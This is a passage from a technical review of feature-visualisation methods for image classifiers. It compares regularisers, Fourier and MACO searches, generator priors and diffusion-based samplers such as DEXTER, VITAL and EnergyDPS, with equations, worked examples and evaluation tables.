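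$$L_\theta(x, y) + \epsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x L_\theta(x, y) \rVert,$$

so adversarial training resembles ordinary training with a penalty on steep input gradients. The network can still use features that take a large change to imitate, such as the shape of a dog, but loses by relying on features that a faint pattern can reverse. This may also be why Srinivas and Fleuret got their most recognisable images from the network with a gradient penalty.

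Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They maximised units in the last hidden layer, starting from photographs or noise and using no regulariser. With the ordinary network, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. With the adversarially trained network, maximising each unit produced recognisable features that were the same across starting images. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which is good evidence that they were not artefacts of the search. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes similar images from a faster form of adversarial training, in which the inner search takes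 only one step.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did the same for classes. They scored the images with the Inception Score, which is high if another classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the activations of synthetic and real images in another network, and lower is better. On ImageNet, their Inception Score was 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, but their FID was 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4. They suspect that their images are still partly adversarial examples that also raise the scoring network's confidence.

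Santurkar and colleagues drew their starting images from a normal distribution fitted to the real photographs of each class, and limited how far the search could move from each starting image. Some of the colour and layout of the results therefore comes from the photographs rather than the classifier.

Robust training can make a classifier much less accurate. One robust classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, far below what the same architecture reaches with ordinary training, although *MAGIC* (2022) reports that a network trained against very small changes can keep high accuracy and still be useful for synthesis. Pictures made with a robust network show what that network has learned, so they cannot explain an ordinary network already in use. Explaining the ordinary network requires constraining the search instead.

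### Penalising large values and sharp differences

The penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ pulls every pixel value towards zero, which corresponds to the average training image if the network subtracts that average from its input. Yosinski and colleagues get the same effect by scaling down the pixel values after each step, $x \leftarrow (1 - \theta)x$. Both methods prevent a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but they also favour grey, low-contrast images, even for a class the network recognises by vivid colours. The penalty does little to reduce noise, because it applies to each pixel separately and noise can be faint.

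Total variation looks at neighbours instead. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), by Mahendran and Vedaldi, used it to reconstruct images from a network's activations, and others soon adopted it for activation maximisation. For one colour channel it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right]^{\beta/2},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column. In a single row of pixels this reduces to the sum of the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power $\beta$. Three rows of four pixels show how it works:

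| Row | Values | Squared length | Total variation, $\beta = 1$ | Total variation, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Sharp edge | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Smooth ramp | 1, 0.33, −0.33, −1 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.3 |

The norm penalty is the same for the alternating row and the sharp edge. The total variation penalty is three times as large for the alternating row, so it suppresses noise. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty for an edge is no larger than for a ramp, and the search favours flat patches with sharp borders. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty for the edge is three times that for the ramp. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a value above 1, despite some loss of sharpness, because a higher value spreads changes over a region instead of concentrating them at points or along curves.

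A total variation penalty suppresses real detail as well as noise, because fur, stripes and the mesh of a fence also consist of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. If a network recognises a leopard by its spots, a strong penalty will fade the spots that the picture should show.

### Blurring and clipping

Instead of adding a penalty to the objective, one can alter the image directly between steps:

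$$x \leftarrow r\!\left( x + \eta \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} \right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is an operation such as a slight blur. Its effect is easiest to follow for a single wave pattern, a set of light and dark stripes. Suppose each gradient step adds strength $g$ to the pattern and each blur multiplies its strength by $k$. The strength then settles at

$$\frac{k}{1-k} \, g.$$

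If the gradient adds $g$ to a pattern's strength at each step, a coarse pattern that keeps 99% of its strength at each blur can grow to $99g$, while a fine pattern that keeps half can only reach $g$. Fine detail stays weak, and survives only if the gradient constantly renews it. This bias towards coarse patterns is much the same as with total variation. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but not across strong edges, reduces it somewhat.

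Yosinski and colleagues noticed that even a smooth image fills up with patterns, because almost every pixel can contribute a little to the score. They also tried zeroing the pixels with the smallest values, or those that contribute least to the score by a linear estimate. This clears the background and leaves the main object, but it could also hide a background that the classifier uses, since many faint pixels can matter together even if none matters alone.

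They tried 300 random combinations of these operations, chose four by eye and recommended looking at all four together. For the same network and the class "gorilla", the four gave visibly different styles, some with fine detail, some smooth and some with only sparse outlines.

### Random shifts and scalings

Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced jitter, which shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step. More generally, the search can maximise the average score over a set of random transformations $\tau$:

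$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \left[ S_c(\tau(x)) \right].$$

In practice, each step uses one random transformation. This suppresses checkerboards well because shifting a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, so changes that raise the score at one step lower it at another and cancel out. A large curve or an eye survives because a small shift barely changes the network's response to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, show that jitter gives larger and crisper structures for the class "tree frog" in AlexNet.

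At every step, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The search therefore favours features that tolerate these changes. If a classifier relied on something in an exact position, such as a date that one camera prints in the corner, the shifts would blur it, and the picture might not reveal the fault.

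None of these operations checks that the image makes sense as a whole. A search for "bell pepper" can still produce pieces of pepper scattered over the picture, because each piece adds to the score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, reduced this by starting with a heavily smoothed search and then updating the centre more often than the edges. The smoothed search tends to produce one blurry object in the middle. The result looks more like a typical ImageNet photograph, but the single central object is partly a product of the method.

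### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns that differ in direction and fineness. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ calculates a coefficient for each wave, and its inverse turns the coefficients back into pixels. *Feature Visualization* searches over the coefficients $z$ and scales each by a fixed weight $w$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones, so $w$ is large for coarse waves and small for fine ones. The weight enters twice in plain gradient ascent, once in the gradient with respect to $z$ and again when $z$ becomes an image. A wave with a weight of 0.01 therefore moves only a ten-thousandth as far per step as a wave with a weight of 1 and the same slope in the image. A similar change of coordinates removes the correlation between the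 colour channels.

This changes the route the search takes, and so which local maximum it approaches. Unlike a blur or a penalty, it rules out no image and leaves the maxima of the score where they were. The article does not settle whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The score kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not reached a maximum. Yet with all other regularisers off, the images still contained less high-frequency noise. If the search stops before the high-frequency waves have had time to grow, the number of steps, 2,560 in the article, is part of the constraint.

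### MACO

The Fourier method worked well on GoogLeNet but less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and found that fine waves were, on average, far stronger in the resulting images than in ImageNet photographs. Their remedy, MACO, holds the strength of every wave constant.

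Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phase. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \left[ S_c\!\left( \tau\!\left( \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}) \right) \right) \right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \, |\mathcal{F}(x)| \, \right],$$

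where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of photographs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the average magnitudes once and store them.
2. Start with random phases, which together with natural magnitudes give a cloudy texture.
3. Turn magnitudes and phases into an image, take a random crop and add a little random noise.
4. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to the phases and update them, leaving the magnitudes alone.
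5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 256 steps in their tests.

The search cannot build up fine noise beyond its natural share, and there is no penalty strength to tune. But it also cannot remove a wave, so every image has the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, whether the class is "chainlink fence" or "seashore", and any energy not used for the object has to go into the background. Fel and colleagues hide unimportant parts of the image with a transparency mask, which fades out areas where the average size of the pixel gradients over the whole search was small.

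The comparison was between 500 class images per network and images from the older Fourier method and from a search over pixels. The networks were two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and a convolutional network, ResNet50V2. One measure was how far the images were from real photographs of the class in the network's own activations, and another was the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Lower is better for both.

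| Network | Measure | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Distance from class photographs | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 |
| FlexiViT | FID | 230.68 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| ViT | Distance from class photographs | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| ViT | FID | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| ResNet50V2 | Distance from class photographs | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| ResNet50V2 | FID | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |

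MACO comes first throughout, but its lead in FID is small. Its lead is larger when six other classifiers have to recognise the images. They correctly identified 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. This suggests that MACO relies less on the quirks of one network, which is not clearly an advantage for someone who wants to find those quirks.

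Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO in tests on FlexiViT and found that fixing the magnitudes did little by itself. Without the mask, crops and noise, MACO had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its transformations. With everything included, MACO reached 211.0 and the Fourier method 259.0. However, MACO's average class score fell from 11.7 with the fixed magnitudes alone to 5.12 with the full method, so the more natural images were much further from the maximum.

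Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict the network's choices. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy the network would favour for a given class. Seeing MACO images without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no synthetic images, and seeing them with the mask multiplied the odds by about 2. The older Fourier images made no significant difference. Fel and colleagues caution that realism does not make an image a good explanation, and that an image may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal a misleading feature the network has learned. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi described MACO but let the magnitudes vary again in their own searches.

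### Local maxima and facets

Even a well-constrained search returns only one image, while a class can have several kinds of example. Suppose the score for "bell pepper" is the larger of two numbers, the amount of red pepper and the amount of green pepper in the picture, and there is room for only one pepper. The score then has two equally high peaks, one all red and one all green. A search that starts with slightly more red climbs to the red peak, and its result doesn't show that a green pepper would score just as highly. In a large picture, different areas can move towards different peaks, producing a pepper with an implausible mix of colours.

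Restarting the search from different random points only sometimes produces varied images of a class. In their 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet photograph plus faint random noise, and different noise led to different images. But according to their later survey, different random starts often lead to similar images. These may all show the kind of example that is easiest for the search to reach.

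*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* chooses its starting images deliberately. For each class, the method takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs, records the 4,096 activations that each produces in a late layer, and reduces these to two dimensions, so that each photograph becomes a point on a plane. It then groups the points into ten clusters, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts a search from each average. For "bell pepper", the ten resulting images included a single red pepper, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park.

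Each average already contains the colours and rough layout of its cluster, so a red start is expected to lead to a red pepper. The images show that the class score can rise from such a start without destroying those colours and that layout, but not that the network has a separate detector for each kind. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters. Some results were still informative. The network classified two of the "grocery store" images first as "custard apple" and "fig" and second as a grocery store, much as it might classify a real photograph of a fruit display.

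The reward for differences between images in *Feature Visualization*, called a diversity term, needs no photographs. For each image $a$, the method computes a table $G^a$, whose entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the product of their activations summed over all positions $u$ in the picture:

$$G^a_{ij} = \sum_{u} h_{u,i}(x_a) \, h_{u,j}(x_a), \qquad C = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \ne a} \cos(G^a, G^b).$$

The search maximises the unit's activation plus a term $C$, which depends on the cosine of the angle between two tables treated as vectors. Because each table sums over positions, it records which features occur together but not where. The term therefore rewards different textures more than different arrangements of the same parts. For a unit that responds to balls, it produced images of several kinds of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Nobody has a principled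 way to decide how different the images should be or how to measure the difference.

### Vision transformers

Most of these constraints date from when image classifiers were convolutional. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi extended the search to the hidden layers of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. Maximising a class score works as before, but hidden units need a new definition because a transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense. It represents each patch of the picture by a vector, called a token, and updates the tokens from layer to layer. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one component of these vectors as a channel, pool its value over all the tokens, and maximise the result. They search over Fourier coefficients and apply random shifts, scalings and rotations.

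In the first two layers, the images showed dots, lines and stripes. By the fifth, they showed complex patterns across the whole picture. The transformer and three convolutional networks all produced recognisable colours and textures for the classes "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which connects every patch to every other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

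The constraint may cause part of the difference. Fel and colleagues had found that the same kind of Fourier search puts far too much fine detail into images for a vision transformer, a problem they did not observe with the older convolutional network VGG. A regulariser that suits one architecture can fail on another, and the failure then looks like a property of the network. But participants in the MACO study also found the transformer harder to predict than either convolutional network, and that study averaged over several kinds of image, so the Fourier method is probably not the only cause.

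### What the regulariser adds to the picture

Engstrom and colleagues object to regularisers in general, because once the search includes a description of what looks good, it is hard to separate the network's contribution from the description's. In the four styles of gorilla, for example, nothing about the network favours the sparse outline over the smooth, blurry ape, so a researcher who published only one of them would have determined part of the finding by that choice. The risk grows with the strength of the constraint, and is greatest for generator networks and diffusion models, which have learned to draw complete photographs. Engstrom and colleagues prefer robust training because it needs no regulariser during the search, but robust training still introduces a human preference when the classifier is trained.

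Defenders of regularisers reply that an unconstrained search produces noise that people can't interpret. Knowing that this noise raises the score is valuable for security, but it doesn't show what the network has learned about the appearance of a bell pepper. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that classifiers are essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images on which they trained. Training never determined how the network should respond to static, so regularisers keep the search near natural images, where training did shape its responses.

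The reply is strongest when an image contains something the regulariser could not have supplied. Blur, decay and clipping contain no information about insects, yet Yosinski and colleagues obtained images of beetles with structure extending over more than 100 pixels. The blur may explain why those images are smooth, but the arrangement of the beetles' parts must come from the network. It is often possible to separate the effects of hand-made constraints from those of the network in this way, because each constraint has an effect simple enough to state in a line.

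## Priors learned from data, and sampling in place of maximising

Since 2016, researchers have also used networks trained on large collections of photographs to keep the search among realistic images. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise.

### Searching the input of a generator

A generator network takes a list of numbers, called a code, and returns an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over the code instead of the pixels. Their generator takes a code of 4,096 numbers. In training, each code was the set of activations that a real photograph produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet, and the generator learned to rebuild the photograph from it. The training penalised differences between the rebuilt image and the photograph, in both pixels and activations, and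 rewarded images that a second network classified as real.

For the search, the generator $G$ stays fixed, like the classifier, and only the code $y$ changes:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \left[ S_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \right].$$

Backpropagation carries the gradient of the class score back to the image, then through the generator to the code. The search can only find images that the generator can produce, which rules out most kinds of noise.

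When the search used codes from a convolutional layer, it produced repeated fragments, possibly because each number described only a small region and nothing in the code determined whether the picture contained one robin or four. Image quality also depended on how well the generator matched the classifier, and was best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50. A poor image of a ResNet class may therefore reflect a mismatch with the generator.

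To find out whether the images reflected the classifier or the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class. They made the copies by cutting the photographs into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the photographs for the third. The generator was trained only on normal photographs, yet for the altered classes it produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. This is good evidence that the classifier controls the layout, colour and sharpness of the image.

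But all three alterations affect the whole picture, and the test does not show whether the generator adds plausible details that the classifier ignores. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that grass in a synthesised image of a lawn mower is some evidence that the classifier has learned to use grass. That inference is weaker with a learned generator, which may draw grass under a mower because photographs usually show it there. It is safer to check such an inference separately, as Nguyen and colleagues did with a network that recognises human activities. Successive frames in the videos they synthesised for it did not flow into one another. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's decision hardly changed.

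The images also lacked variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different random starts led to nearly the same close-up against a green background. It resembled the highest-scoring training photographs more than the class as a whole. Later that year, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, recast the search as sampling. If $p(x)$ describes how plausible an image is, each step becomes

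$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p_c(x_t) + \text{noise}.$$

The first gradient makes the image more plausible, the second moves it towards the class, and the noise keeps the search moving between different examples. Older methods are special cases without noise. A search with no regulariser sets $\epsilon_1$ to zero, and a norm penalty amounts to assuming that plausible images follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

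The first gradient was estimated with a network trained to remove noise, since the difference between its output and its input points towards more plausible images. This worked poorly on pixels and better on the generator's codes, and the best version produced clearly more varied pictures. However, drawing samples in proportion to $p(x)\,p_c(x)$ requires the weights on both gradients to equal half the variance of the noise. In one version, the classifier's gradient had a weight of 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00001, so that version must still have behaved much like a search for a peak.

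### Steering a diffusion model with words

Diffusion models have since replaced these generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to photographs. It then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, also takes a text prompt that guides the result.

*DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches over the prompt given to Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion converts each word into a list of numbers, and DiffExplainer adjusts such lists directly to maximise a chosen activation. The resulting prompt need not correspond to readable words.

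*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words. It starts from a sentence with blanks, of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, supplies the words, Stable Diffusion draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the image. All three networks stay fixed. The search adjusts only a list of 768 numbers in front of the sentence, which influences BERT's choice of words, to raise the log-probability of the class. The gradient is weak after passing back through three networks, so a second term in the objective favours the words that have worked best so far. Without that term, the share of images that the classifier put in the intended class fell from 75% to 12%.

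The test covered 30 ImageNet classes. Human annotators had labelled the classifier's five strongest features for each class, and judged all five to be incidental, such as background, in 15 classes and part of the object in the other 15. The table gives the percentage of images, out of 100 per class, that the classifier put in the intended class.

| Source of the prompt | Classes with incidental features | Classes with object features |
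|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| DiffExplainer, captioned | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 |

DEXTER's search is hardly better than typing the class name when the classifier relies on the object, but it is 20 percentage points better when the classifier relies on something else. Results varied widely between classes. The difference suggests that the search finds context that the class name leaves out.

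Better evidence comes from Waterbirds, a data set in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER's words all referred to the background: "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training photographs by background, and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training.

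DEXTER also has a language model write a report on the classifier from captions of the images. In one test, the training photographs of people aged 20 to 29 showed too many men. The report listed this as a possible bias, but it also listed a possible bias in skin tone and facial features that the experimenters had not planted. People rated such reports 4.01 out of 5 on average, which shows that they found the reports convincing, but not that every bias listed was real.

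DEXTER scored 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89 and the 2016 generator 0.74 on a measure that compares an image with the phrases "Good photo" and "Bad photo". In a study with 100 participants, DEXTER's images better matched the meaning and context of the parts of photographs that activated a feature, while DiffExplainer's better matched their shape, texture and colour. Searching for words, as DEXTER does, may therefore lose visual detail that is hard to name. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class on high-end hardware.

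### Matching the features of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses no generator, so nothing in the image can come from one. Its method adjusts pixels until the distribution of the classifier's internal activations matches the distribution for real photographs, usually 50 from the class.

A channel with four positions is enough to show how this works. Suppose its activations for the current image are 2, 9, 8 and 7, because a pattern appears three times. In the photographs, the sorted activations average 0, 1, 1 and 6, because the pattern usually appears once. VITAL pairs the values by rank:

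| Position | Current activation | Rank | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | lowest | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | highest | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | third | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | second | 1 |

The loss is the average squared difference, which is 24.5 here. Most of it comes from the two surplus copies at positions 3 and 4, so gradient descent weakens those copies most. The procedure does this for every channel in several layers. It does not account for where in the picture an activation occurs, so it can produce a Persian cat with its parts in the wrong places.

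For hidden units, the reference images are the patches of photographs that activate the unit most. A unit that responds to beaks may often fire when grass is nearby, and matching activations without weighting them would then produce grass in the image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often the classifier under study labelled their images correctly, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did. They compared VITAL with MACO, with the older Fourier search and with DeepInversion, which maximises the class score while matching simpler feature statistics. ViT-L-16 is a vision transformer. All figures are percentages.

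| Images | ResNet-50, own label | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 | 99.80 | 68.17 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 | – | – |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 | 44.33 | 3.93 |
| Fourier | 21.30 | 6.73 | 25.30 | 1.67 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11 | – | 64.78 |

In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also received the highest ratings. When participants described images without knowing the class, their descriptions of VITAL's images came closest to the right word. Another 42 people took the prediction test from the MACO study, choosing between two partly covered photographs. For classes, all answers were correct with VITAL and DeepInversion, compared with 92.86% with MACO and 90.48% with the Fourier search. For hidden units, 95.24% were correct with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the Fourier search. This second study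 covered only four classes and nine hidden units, and nearly everyone did well with any method. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

These results show that the images are recognisable, but they don't show how the network computes its class scores. For a class, VITAL picks photographs by their label and matches the image's activations to theirs in layers up to the last hidden one. It doesn't use the weights that turn those activations into class scores, so changing those weights would leave the picture the same. The picture shows how the network represents photographs of the class, which may include features the classifier doesn't need. Görgün and colleagues saw this with "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The usual image showed the whole mushroom, but when they weighted activations by their contribution to the class, little more than the cap and its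 colour remained. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how faithful it is to the classifier.

The image also depends on the choice of reference photographs. Adding 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set reduced the share of images that CLIP recognised from 66.62% to 47.30%. The unchanged classifier still gave 99.93% of the images the intended label, so the classifier's label is a poor check on how much of an image comes from the reference set.

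### From a peak to a distribution

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the trouble starts with asking for a single best image. Let $s(x)$ be the score of interest, such as a class score or the value of a hidden feature, and $R(x)$ a penalty. Define a probability distribution over images by

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\exp\left(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\right)}{C},$$

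where the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its logarithm is $s(x) - \lambda R(x) - \log C$, so the image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the peak, or mode, of $\pi$. Activation maximisation with a penalty therefore finds the most probable image under a distribution that the penalty partly defines. The factor $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$ acts as a prior, and for most penalties it is a crude description of photographs.

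They propose to look for a whole distribution of images instead. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images while reaching a required average score $m$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[ \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \right],$$

which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$. The solution is

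$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right],$$

with $\beta \ge 0$ chosen so that the average score under $q$ is $m$. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

To see why nothing does better, take any other distribution $r$ with an average score of at least $m$. Since $\log(q/p) = \beta s - \log Z$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_r[s] - \log Z.$$

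For $q$ itself the same formula gives $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \beta m - \log Z$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) + \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_r[s] - m\right).$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so $r$ is never closer to natural images than $q$. This applies to the common practice of showing only photographs whose score exceeds a threshold, and to searches over prompts. If no prompt produces the distribution $q$, any prompt that reaches the same score must produce a distribution further from natural images than $q$ is.

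One of the features that Zhou and colleagues studied responded to tennis. Images with moderate values showed green courts and painted lines, while those with the highest values always contained a ball. A simplified version with invented numbers and $\beta = 2$ shows what tilting does:

| Image | Score | Share of natural images | Share after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tennis | 0 | 90% | 42.6% |
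| Court without a ball | 1 | 9% | 31.5% |
| Ball | 2 | 1% | 25.9% |

The average score rises from 0.11 to 0.83. A search for the maximum would return only the ball, so a viewer would not learn that the feature also responds to courts.

### An untypical peak

In an image with many pixels, the mode can look unlike almost everything that the distribution contains. Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which has 3,072 values. Suppose that under $p$ each value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and that the score is $s(x) = u \cdot x$ for some fixed pattern $u$ of length 1. With $\beta = 5$, the tilted distribution is

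$$q(x) \propto e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2 / 2}\, e^{5\, u \cdot x} \propto e^{-\lVert x - 5u \rVert^2 / 2},$$

a normal distribution centred on $5u$. Its mode is $5u$, an image of length 5 and score 5. A typical sample is $5u$ plus 3,072 independent random values, so its length is about $\sqrt{25 + 3072} \approx 56$. The score of a sample averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1.

The mode and the samples score about the same, but the mode has less than a tenth of the samples' contrast. If a pixel value of zero is grey, the mode is a nearly uniform grey with a faint pattern. Samples almost never look like this. The chance that a sample lies within half the usual distance of the mode is at most $e^{-432}$, by a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove.

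The mode is still the better explanation in one respect, because it shows only the pattern $u$. In a typical sample, random variation accounts for 99% of the squared length, so nobody could see the pattern without averaging many samples. Real photographs are not independent noise, so sampled photographs can show recognisable objects, but a viewer still has to compare several to work out what they have in common.

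### How EnergyDPS draws samples

To sample from $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}/Z$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as a stand-in for $p$. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, needs no text prompt and no further training. The model treats a noisy image at step $i$ as a mixture,

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_i}\; \text{noise},$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The diffusion model supplies an estimate $u_i$ of the gradient of $\log p_i(x_i)$, which points towards more plausible images at that noise level. The sampler works backwards from the last step:

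1. Start with an image of pure noise.
2. Estimate the clean image that the noisy one conceals, $\hat x_0 = \left(x_i + (1 - \bar\alpha_i)\, u_i\right) / \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$.
3. Take the model's ordinary step, which combines $x_i$ and $\hat x_0$ and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Compute the score of $\hat x_0$ and its gradient with respect to $x_i$, and add $\zeta_i\, \beta\, \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$ to the result, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.
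5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The score uses the clean estimate because the network under study learned from clean photographs, and its response to heavy noise would mean little.

EnergyDPS samples from $q$ only approximately. An exact sampler would add the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_i\right]$, which averages over every clean image that could underlie the noisy one. EnergyDPS instead scores a single estimate of the clean image, which early in sampling is a blur of many possibilities. Zhou and colleagues accept this error because learning the exact correction would take a separate training run for every feature. They also switch the guidance off whenever the score exceeds a cap, a rule that is not part of the formula for $q$.

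### The study on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the sampler on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that Meta trained without labels. They visualised 100 features from a sparse autoencoder variant, so the results concern hidden features rather than class scores. They tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer to reach similar average feature values, between 15.3 and 16.5.

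Four people and two AI models then saw four images for each feature and method, without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4, where 1 meant no visible shared concept, 2 a vague hint of one, 3 a reasonably visible one and 4 a very clear one.

| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite | Seconds per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
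| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 | 14.6 GB |
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 | 7.8 GB |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 | 26.5 GB |

All six raters rated EnergyDPS highest, though its lead over MACO varied widely from person to person. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The four people's individual scores average 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, slightly different from the combined figures in the table, but the conclusion is the same. The raters' descriptions also agreed with each other most for EnergyDPS.

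Zhou and colleagues describe their MACO baseline as a direct search over pixels, but the original MACO searches over the phases of the waves that make up the image, so it is unclear how well the original would have done in their comparison.

DEXTER failed on one feature, where its best image reached a value of 1.4 and the other methods reached about 15. Words that describe a class well may not be able to describe a texture or a fragment of a shape. Searching all of ImageNet for the photographs with the highest values needs neither prompts nor a generator, but it took 4,252 seconds per feature.

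The ratings measure whether people see a shared concept, but not whether it is the right one, and hidden features have no labels to check it against. If a diffusion model generated four clear pictures of the same irrelevant object, raters could reasonably give them a 4.

### Plausible additions and hidden cues

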